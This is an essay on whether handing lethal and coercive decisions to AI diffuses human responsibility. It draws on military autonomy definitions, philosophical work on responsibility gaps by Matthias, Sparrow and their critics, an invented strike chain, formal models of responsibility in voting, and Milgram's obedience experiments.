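# Does delegating lethal and coercive decisions to AI diffuse human responsibility?

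## What is being handed to machines, and what does it mean to be responsible?

Armed forces, police and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to kill, arrest, detain or penalise. The software may only suggest a name and leave the decision to a person, or it may carry the decision out. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether this weakens human responsibility, partly because "autonomous" can describe very different machines and "responsible" can describe several different relations between a person and a harm.

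A lethal decision is a decision to use force that the decision-maker expects to kill someone, such as an air force officer's order to strike a house where a militia leader is sleeping with a missile. A coercive decision uses the authority of the state to impose a burden on a person, whether or not that person agrees, as when a benefits official stops a claimant's payments and demands last year's money back. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff describes criminal punishment as a coercive burden of this kind, which takes away people's freedom or money. Arrest, detention and benefit penalties do the same, often before any court has looked at the case. An agency can repay money it took by mistake, but no one can reverse a mistaken killing.

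### How much the machine does

Much of the debate uses terms from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that act partly or wholly on their own. Its glossary distinguishes three degrees of delegation.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and rank possible targets, but a person selects which to attack. The person must choose a specific target or group, such as "that column of tanks", rather than a category, such as "any tank of this model". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon classes supervised weapons as autonomous because the machine still picks the target. Academics more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve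 an attack, or "on the loop", who can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 guide to these terms, roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones.

The same levels of human control apply to coercive decisions. A benefits agency can have software flag a claimant for fraud but require a caseworker to approve the penalty. It can let the software send penalty letters while a caseworker has the power to cancel them. Or it can let the software send the letters without human review.

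The hardware alone does not determine which degree of autonomy applies. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells Altius drones that can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. According to Just Security, a drone that could act alone is then semi-autonomous by choice. The facts can also be disputed. After a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters without any link to an operator, a description the manufacturer rejects. The degree of autonomy can also change during an operation. If a commander selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether drones that then search for each tank are still attacking the target the commander selected.

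At every degree of autonomy, the Pentagon requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have deliberately left that phrase vague, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. The directive's definitions may change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

Definitions written for weapons also miss much delegation that happens before anyone aims a weapon. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets or suspects, for a person to approve. The software doesn't fire anything, but a pilot may drop a conventional bomb on a person whom no human would have thought of attacking without its list. Letting software recommend options is, on paper, the mildest degree of delegation. How mild it is in practice depends on whether the person approving actually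 checks the recommendation, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

### Four things called responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a reckless and incompetent captain who lost his ship. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) recounts it, Hart used the word "responsibility" for the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his legal liability. Arguments about AI shift between meanings of "responsibility" in much the same way, and four of these meanings matter most.

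A person causes a harm when their conduct helps bring it about. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, and psychologists usually measure it by asking. They also study the sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions, which they measure using ratings or people's perception of time. A person morally deserves blame when it would be fair to criticise them for what happened. A person is answerable in law or office when a court, a superior, a parliament or the public can demand an account from them and impose consequences if the account is poor. In war, this includes command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

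An example without AI shows how all four kinds of responsibility differ. A court clerk, in a hurry, types the wrong date of birth on an arrest warrant. A police officer compares the warrant with a woman's identity card, finds that everything matches, and arrests her. She spends the night in a cell. Both the clerk and the officer caused this. The officer feels dreadful about it for weeks, although he did everything anyone could ask of him. The clerk deserves blame but feels nothing because she never hears what happened. The police chief, who was on holiday, has to explain the arrest to the city council.

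Duff distinguishes answering for something from taking the blame for it, which people often treat as the same thing. If I tell you that I drove into your parked car, you will expect an explanation before you decide whether to blame me. I may have swerved to avoid a child, or the steering may have failed although I maintain the car well. Either reason may clear me, but I still owe you an explanation. If I admit that I was not paying attention, you can blame me.

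In criminal courts, the prosecution must usually prove both the act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, before a defendant has to answer for the act. Legislators can change this requirement. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food has to answer for it once the prosecution proves the sale, and she escapes conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Parliament made her answerable by passing a law, but it could not make her deserve blame that way.

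### The control principle

Accounts of who deserves blame usually start from the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states roughly that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things under their control. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, your urge to blame her fades. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the case of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure.

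Foresight is, strictly speaking, a separate condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John had full control over pressing the button, but if he thought it was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him for the broken arm. Blaming him seems less wrong if a sign above the button warned that it started the treadmill and he had not bothered to read it. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant.

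Hart based answerability on the capacity to understand what bears on one's action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. The conditions of control and foresight can together be called the "control principle", which holds that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.

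Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some think John must have believed that Mary in particular might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for policymakers, who often know that a system will harm someone but cannot know whom.

The principle has a well-known difficulty, which philosophers call moral luck. Suppose two careful people forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of his car. Most of us would blame him more, although only luck separates him from the other driver. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that luck also shapes our circumstances and characters, so a strict application of the principle leaves almost nothing for which anyone could deserve blame. The principle therefore works better as a way to compare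 people's responsibility than as a threshold for blame. We can ask who had more control, and who was better placed to foresee the harm, without settling whether anyone's control is ever complete.

### Spreading it, shifting it, or having nobody to bear it

People who worry that AI erodes responsibility may mean any of several things. In *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), the psychologist Albert Bandura describes how people play down their own part in a harm by diffusing responsibility or displacing it. *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives examples of both. "We all said OK" diffuses responsibility among a group, while "Silly environmental regulations forced us" displaces it onto regulations. An official who explains an arrest by saying "the system flagged him" displaces it onto a machine.

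People can be mistaken when they divide the blame for a decision among everyone involved or shift it to software. If ten officers sign an unlawful order and each feels a tenth of the responsibility, each may still deserve full blame. An official who blames the software may have had an hour to check its output and never opened the file. In such cases someone does deserve blame, but that person does not feel responsible or others cannot identify them.

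A responsibility gap arises when someone should answer for a harm but no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can produce such gaps, because no human controls or foresees what the machine does and the machine itself cannot bear blame. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues instead that responsibility stays with the people who design a system and hand authority to it. His position is philosophical and rests partly on a strict definition of moral agency, and no experiment could establish it.

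The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Telling an officer that the decision is hers might cure diffusion, and refusing to accept "the system flagged him" as an excuse might cure displacement. Neither would close a true gap. That would require changing who controls the machine and what they know about it, or no longer using it.

### An invented strike chain

Real cases involve secrecy and disputed facts, so an invented one is useful for testing these ideas. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes a fictional strike. Software scores a man seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy force, just enough to class him as a member. An analyst who cannot read the original messages has three minutes to review the evidence, and command quickly approves the strike. The chain below is similar but adds the people who built the system and the politician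 who permitted it.

A country is fighting a militia across its border. Its defence ministry buys a decision-support system that scores every adult in the area from 0 to 100 on how closely their phone contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. The system recommends anyone above 80 as a target. One evening it recommends a baker with a score of 84. His phone number used to belong to his cousin, who is a fighter. The analyst passes the recommendation on, the approving officer authorises the strike, and a missile kills the baker and two of his children.

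| Link in the chain | What they know | What they do not know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the system performed in tests, and that the tests included few people from this region | Whom the system recommends | The sale, and later updates |
| Data engineer | That relatives here often share or pass on phones, so some records tie a number to the wrong person | Which of those records will matter | The use of the phone data, until the system goes live |
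| Target-recommending system | Nothing in the human sense; it computes a score | – | Nothing; it only leaves out people who score 80 or less |
| Analyst | The baker's score and a one-page summary of the evidence | That phones change hands, and how the system weighs the evidence | Any single recommendation, within five minutes |
| Approving officer | The analyst's note, a map and an estimate of bystanders | What the phone records contain | Any single strike |
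| Commander | The number of strikes each day and the damage reports | What is in the individual files | The pace of strikes, or all use of the system |
| Minister | That some recommendations will be wrong | Which ones, and whether the test results hold in this war | The whole programme, but not a strike already under way |

The minister accepted an error rate of one in twenty, based on the supplier's tests. A government could plausibly do this. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking.

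But "one in twenty" can mean that one in every twenty people the system recommends is not a fighter, or that the system wrongly recommends one in every twenty civilians. The second is far worse. Suppose 100,000 adults live in the area, 2,000 of them fighters, and the system correctly recommends 1,800 of the fighters. Wrongly recommending a twentieth of the 98,000 civilians would add 4,900 innocent people to the list, and nearly three quarters of its names would be wrong. The minister accepted the error rate in the first sense. If the system recommends 1,000 people, she can expect about 50 of them not to be fighters, but she can't know that the baker will be one of the 50.

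The chain currently has the lowest degree of delegation, because a person approves every strike. If the procedure changed slightly, so that strikes went ahead unless the officer cancelled them within thirty seconds, the officer would be supervising a machine that acts. If the officer and the analyst were removed, the machine would be acting alone. In every version, the knowledge that might have saved the baker is scattered. The engineer knows that phones change hands but has never heard of the baker, while the analyst has the baker's file open but doesn't know about the phones.

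## Can many contributors leave no one responsible?

Six people and one machine contributed to the baker's death in the invented strike chain, and none of the six people knew enough to foresee it. Organisations produced cases like this long before they had AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard, even in principle, to find anyone who is responsible for the result.

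### Thompson's case for blaming individuals

When many people contribute to a harm, others tend to blame the person in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The head of a ministry may have had no way to prevent a particular death. Blaming the ministry as a whole makes either everyone who works there equally to blame or nobody, whatever they personally did. Thompson accepts that a court may fine an organisation, as long as the search for responsible people continues.

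In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) asks whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted without the kind of ignorance or compulsion that would excuse them. These two conditions are close to the control principle. Thompson thinks far more officials meet them than we usually suppose, because the excuses officials give are weak.

People in a large organisation can often truthfully say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the approving officer had been ill, a colleague would probably have signed. But if this excuses the officer, it also excuses the colleague and everyone else who might have signed, so nobody is responsible for the death. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had done enough to bring that outcome about.

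"I didn't know" is not a much better excuse. An executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she could not foresee who would make which one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, the minister in the strike chain cannot excuse herself by saying that she had never heard of the baker. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. The analyst could not give himself more than five minutes, but he could have declined to pass on a recommendation that he had no time to check.

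Thompson admits that this only goes so far. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, we can blame every individual for what they did wrong and still find that the harm is much bigger than all their faults combined. His solution is to make particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. They must watch for structural flaws and fix them or recommend a fix. If they fail, we know whom to blame next time. These overseers need to be independent of the people they oversee but also know a great deal about them, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet. Thompson notes that the proposal also increases the number of people involved.

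Investigators often avoid naming anyone. The commission on the September 11 attacks wrote that it did not aim to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that if a single paragraph had criticised Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, the *New York Times* would have written about nothing else. He may well have been right, but Thompson argues that a report that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the people who have to make the next decision.

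### Three officers and a vote

Thompson's questions leave a lot to judgement. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, work with an exact definition instead. In their model, people act once each, in a fixed order, and everyone knows what the people before them did. A formula, γ, specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. A person is responsible if γ turns out false and if, when their turn came, they had an action that would have made γ true whatever anyone after them did. In symbols, person *i* out of *n* is responsible when this is true:

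¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here vᵢ is person *i*'s choice. A procedure is gap-free if at least one person is responsible whenever γ is false, and diffusion-free if more than one person is never responsible at once. This definition of diffusion is narrower than the one psychologists use, since it depends only on how many people are responsible and not on what they feel.

Suppose three officers vote on whether to strike the baker's house, and any one of them can veto the strike. All three approve. Each could have saved the baker by refusing, so all three are responsible, even though each can blame the other two.

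Now suppose that a majority decides. The officers vote in order, and again all three approve. The first could have voted no, but the other two could still have outvoted her. The second could have voted no, but that would have left the decision to the third. By the time the third officer votes, the strike already has its majority. None of them could have prevented it alone, so by this definition no one is responsible. Other votes give different results:

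| Votes that approve the strike, in order | Who could have guaranteed that it did not happen |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody |
| Yes, no, yes | The third officer |
| No, yes, yes | The second and third officers |

Majority voting can therefore produce a gap, a single responsible officer or diffusion, depending on how the votes fall.

It is hard to believe that these officers escape blame because of the voting rule, since they did the same thing with the same information under both rules. Thompson's version of causation avoids this result. If one surplus vote is set aside, each of the remaining two was necessary, so every yes vote counts as a cause. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members are. The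 gap in the table comes from requiring that a person could have *guaranteed* a different outcome, which is a lot to ask of one voter.

The gap is more troubling in some cases. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board can't guarantee that an innocent prisoner lives, because the governor can still refuse, and once the board has refused, the governor can't save the prisoner either. Jiang and Naumov point out that on another common definition both are responsible when both refuse, because each did something that made the execution certain. An army would recreate this problem if its software launched each strike unless two officers both objected.

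Changing the order in which people act can make someone responsible for a group's failure. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If they all dress at the same time and fail to match, no one could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she dresses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible when neither does.

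A companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), considers who is responsible for a gap itself. In the unanimous majority vote, either of the first two officers could have voted no, which would have ensured that at least one person was responsible for any strike. The paper calls these officers second-order responsible, meaning that they are responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. If a gap remains at that level, one can ask who is responsible for that gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov proved that with *n* people who each act once in turn, this always ends in a responsible person by the *n*th level. The result is mathematically reassuring, but a grieving family may not be satisfied to learn that somebody is third-order responsible.

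The main result of their work on gaps and diffusion is that checking a procedure for either is hard. If the procedure's rules are written as a logical formula, deciding whether it is diffusion-free is "Π₂-complete", and deciding whether it is gap-free is "Π₃-complete". A Π₂ question has the form "for every choice of these, is there a choice of those that works?", and a Π₃ question adds another "for every". "Complete" means as hard as any question in that class. No method can answer such questions quickly in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Surprisingly, checking that there is always exactly one responsible person is only Π₂-complete, so it appears easier than checking for gaps alone.

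Jiang and Naumov conclude that organisations can't find a good procedure just by testing candidates. This seems too pessimistic for most real approval chains, because a chain with a dozen yes-or-no decisions has 4,096 possible combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

### Five people who are each right 98% of the time

Small errors, like votes, can make people lose track of who is responsible. Suppose a strike decision has five steps: matching a phone to a person, scoring that person, reviewing the file, locating the house and approving the attack. Each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and an error at any step makes the decision wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of decisions contain an error. If every error means striking the wrong person, that is nearly twice the one in twenty that the minister accepted.

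Over 1,000 decisions, each contributor makes about 20 mistakes and can truthfully say they were right 98% of the time. About 96 decisions go wrong, and in about 92 of those, exactly one step failed. So almost every wrong decision can be traced to a single mistake if the records are good enough. The person who made that mistake may not deserve blame, since even a careful person can be wrong 2% of the time.

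Whoever joined the five steps together is responsible for the resulting 9.6%. No single contributor chose it or could see it from their own part of the work, but a commander could have calculated it in a minute. Thompson wants to make somebody responsible in advance for this kind of flaw.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. The cousin's old phone number misled the system, and the analyst then read a summary based on the same record. If everyone relies on the same bad data, they all make mistakes in the same cases. There may then be fewer bad decisions than if the errors were independent (only 2%, if the errors always coincide), but nobody later in the process will catch them.

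### Matthias: machines that learn

None of this requires AI. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create a new problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By the control principle, it is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes how it will behave, and the operator takes over control by using it as described. If it behaves as described, the operator is responsible. If it does not, the manufacturer is.
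3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do.
4. The operator often can't supervise it, because it has better information, works too fast or runs where no expert is available.
5. So some harms occur over which nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

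One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses an important meeting, and his company loses money. The manufacturer can perhaps prove that the lifts will get close to the best possible average waiting time, but that doesn't guarantee how they will perform on a particular morning. The lifts also learn by trial and error, so they have to make some errors to improve, and a programmer couldn't remove every error without also removing the learning.

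The argument is weakest where it infers that nobody is responsible for the failure because nobody could predict it. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter, but his critics think it is the main issue.

### Sparrow: machines that choose whom to kill

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but those reasons don't justify it. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft does it.

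Sparrow starts from the premise that in a just war, someone must be able to take responsibility for each death, including the deaths of enemies. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. The relatives of those killed are entitled to know who killed them and why. Accidents happen in any war, but no army may use a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible.

He then considers who might be responsible, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither intended nor predicted. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

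Sparrow argues that the more a machine really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice. Commanders seem the obvious people to hold responsible because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but shells do not select their targets.

We could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that we would take seriously. Sparrow doubts that machines ever will be able to. If they could suffer that way, they would be moral persons, and sending them to die would be no better than sending human soldiers. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but can't bear full responsibility for them.

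He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His conclusion applies to future machines, since he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. He thinks requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that battles keep getting faster and an army that waits for a human will lose to one that doesn't. He sees a version of the problem even when a human decides. If an AI wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile on a pilot's display, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting it down.

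### What the sceptics deny

Kneer and Christen, whose wheel example illustrated the control principle, reduce these arguments to two premises: self-learning machines cannot be morally responsible, and in some situations no human can justly be held responsible either. They add that nobody defends blaming robots. That may be slightly too strong, since The Gradient published *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, but most of the dispute is about the humans. They name Johannes Himmelreich and Peter Königs among the philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, and who could see blaming the commander as the correct response to Sparrow's case. Since these sceptics don't propose blaming the aircraft, they must reject the premise about humans.

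Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain how a human could be responsible for something he did not control. They use Sparrow's own comparison, to child soldiers, against him. We readily hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the adults who armed its child soldiers responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a task to someone who lacks the competence for it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. If I let a learner drive my car alone and they crash, I can't excuse myself by saying that I wasn't steering. Similarly, a commander or politician may deserve blame for sending out a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict.

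This reply is strong when using the weapon is likely to result in unjust killings. But suppose the army tested it thoroughly and found that it makes fewer mistakes than human soldiers. Using it is then not obviously negligent, even though it will someday kill the wrong person.

Simpson and Müller apply the engineering idea of tolerance to this case. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions. A driver is responsible for a collapse if he takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit, and a builder is responsible if he put too much sand in the concrete. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, and building for such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the collapse may be no one's fault. Similarly, regulators might accept that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug. The company that sells the drug is responsible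 for those hallucinations because it knew they would happen, but it may not be blameworthy.

Simpson and Müller therefore concede what they call a "blameworthiness gap". They also reject Sparrow's premise about just war, arguing that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, which it can do even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. The minister who set the tolerance at one error in twenty then has to defend that number. She has to explain it to the baker's family even if it was reasonable, and if it was reckless, she deserves blame for his death although she had never heard of him.

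The philosopher Sven Nyholm holds the same person responsible, but for a different reason. As Kneer and Christen summarise him, supervisors sometimes can and must answer for harm done by the people they supervise, and the same applies when they supervise an AI. This argument only works if the supervisor has real control. A head nurse can answer for a trainee because she can watch him, correct him and send him home. A commander who can do none of these things with a machine is a supervisor in name only, which is the problem Matthias raises when he claims that some machines are impossible to supervise. The commander may still deserve blame, but for having used the machine, as Simpson and Müller argue.

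Others appeal to institutions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, wants institutions to assign responsibility in advance and divide it. A manufacturer might pay compensation, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might bear criminal liability. To keep this fair, he asks which rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the general, the company director or the young lieutenant. Such rules can ensure that someone is answerable, but like the law on unsafe food, they can't by themselves make that person deserve blame. Smith openly accepts this because he thinks individual moral responsibility is the wrong basis for the system.

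*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply published in the same journal as Sparrow's paper, contends that he assumes an incoherent picture of autonomous weapons. The objection has some force. Sparrow's argument needs a machine that chooses freely enough to excuse its commander but not freely enough to be guilty, and he admits that the sense in which it "could" choose otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". If the machine's choices are only outputs that are hard to predict, it looks more like artillery again.

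### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" and Simpson and Müller "deflationists". They argue that both sides focus too narrowly on blame, when AI threatens at least four kinds of responsibility.

- A **culpability gap** occurs when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.
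- A **moral accountability gap** occurs when people can't explain their own actions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. The analyst in the strike chain can't explain to the approving officer why the baker scored 84.
- A **public accountability gap** occurs when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because the important choices were made by data analysts at a private company.
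- An **active responsibility gap** occurs when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The data engineer knew that phones change hands and may have considered that somebody else's problem.

This helps show how much the sceptics' replies leave open. Even if the minister is to blame for the baker's death, the analyst still can't explain the score. The active responsibility gap also differs in kind, because it exists before anyone is hurt. The engineer might well deserve blame afterwards, so there may be no gap in Matthias's sense.

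Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims are less likely to be compensated. The public may also look for a scapegoat, since people can still want to punish someone when no one can fairly be punished. This mismatch is known as the retribution gap.

### What AI adds to many hands

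A bureaucracy can produce all four gaps without a computer, but AI makes them worse in several ways. The most familiar is opacity. Matthias contrasts older expert systems, whose rules a programmer could read and correct one by one, with neural networks, whose behaviour people mostly have to infer from tests. A clerk who puts the wrong man on a list can at least tell an investigator what she was thinking. In the five-step example, most bad decisions contained a single error that somebody could find. If that error is inside the scoring system, investigators may never find it. This can happen even if the system stops learning once it is in use, so an army can't avoid the problem just by freezing its software.

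Opacity also undermines the formal model, in which everyone knows what the people before them did. The approving officer knows that the system recommended the baker, but not on what basis. He keeps his full formal power to veto, but has no particular reason to use it on this file rather than the previous one.

An AI system can act too fast for a commander to veto its decision. Smith imagines a drone clearing a building ahead of a team of soldiers. It decides in a split second that a person in the room is a combatant, and kills them before the commander can say anything. He also can't easily interpret the data from its sensors, such as radar and lidar. A stop button would make him look responsible without giving him a real chance to prevent the death.

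AI also brings in people who are far away, often in both time and distance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the contributors to a single crash involving a partly automated car: the driver, the manufacturer, the separate companies that supplied the digital systems and the machine learning, the standards body, the traffic regulator, the licensing agency, and other drivers whose past journeys became training data. Those drivers could not have known they were contributing to a crash.

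Some distant contributors bear more responsibility. Smith, who has taught military ethics to American officers and midshipmen, describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. The results indirectly influence which equipment the armed forces buy and how they train people to use it. His students learn that they must take responsibility for preventing war crimes, but the simulations that help determine what equipment they will have include no civilians.

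## Do people who follow orders feel less responsible?

People who contribute to a death may feel responsible even when it is unclear who deserves blame, and that feeling can affect whether they object in time. In the invented strike chain, the analyst has five minutes to stop a recommendation, and he is more likely to use them if he sees himself as killing the baker. Psychologists have studied this sense of responsibility since the 1960s, mostly by getting volunteers to hurt someone on another person's instructions.

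### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited local men, telling them it was for a study of memory. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher". The "learner", who was secretly working for Milgram, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. Each time the learner got a word pair wrong, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock machine, whose 30 switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the baseline version, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

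Milgram counted a man as obedient only if he reached 450 volts. He ran many variants, usually with 40 people in each, and gave these rates in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Variant | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in the next room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 30% |
| Another "teacher" presses the switches while the participant does a subsidiary task | 92.5% |

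The last variant most resembles a modern strike chain, where few people fire anything themselves. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) cites it as evidence that harm seems less bad to people when somebody else carries it out. Another possible explanation is that a man who only reads out word pairs can't stop the shocks just by refusing to press a switch. He has to interfere with someone else, and he may doubt that it would work.

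People can also obey an order and still feel partly responsible. Milgram asked 118 participants afterwards to divide the responsibility among themselves, the experimenter and the learner, who was the victim. Those who had obeyed took about 36% themselves, while those who had defied the experimenter took about 48%. Both groups gave the experimenter nearly the same share, just under 40%, but the obedient participants gave the learner 25%, compared with 13% from the defiant ones. They may have been justifying what they had already done.

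### An instrument or a willing helper?

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which a person who accepts someone's authority comes to see himself as an instrument for carrying out the authority's wishes. He still feels responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but he stops feeling responsible for what the job does to other people. In Bandura's terms, he displaces responsibility onto the person in charge.

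The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think this explanation makes the participants far too passive. In their account, engaged followership, people gave shocks because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. They point out that only Milgram's fourth phrase is plainly an order. When the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who heard that phrase continued. This is striking, but only people who had already resisted three times heard it.

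Haslam, Reicher and their colleagues also had people judge how strongly each of Milgram's variants would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. The variants with higher ratings had produced more obedience. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar object that the judges were mostly academic psychologists and first-year psychology students, who may side with a scientist more readily than other people do.

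The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about how responsible people feel. If people obey by giving up control to an authority, those who identify with him most should feel least responsible. If they obey by adopting his goals as their own, those who identify with him most should feel more responsible, since they are doing something they believe in. Le and Caspar tested this on 70 people in Ghent, who heard 96 recorded orders. Two thirds of the orders were to give another volunteer a real and mildly painful shock. People who identified strongly with the experimenter disobeyed about as often as the others and felt about as responsible.

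That result is weak evidence against both accounts. Even the group with "low" identification averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few participants were indifferent to the experimenter. Participants who felt more responsible did refuse harmful orders more often, but the link was barely significant. They also rated their responsibility at the end, so refusing may have made them feel more responsible.

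The dispute matters in practice because it affects whether superiors could change an analyst's behavior by convincing him that the decision was his. This might work on an analyst in an agentic state, but one who believes in the war may already feel that the decision is his and approve the strike anyway.

### How far to trust the numbers

The main doubt about Milgram's data is whether his participants believed the shocks were real. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) notes that some may have sensed they were in a simulation. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% said they had fully believed the learner was in pain, and another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished report from Milgram's archive and found that participants who believed the shocks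 were real were more likely to disobey. If so, the 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Perry had earlier listened to recordings of the sessions and found that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted phrases and argued with people who wanted to stop.

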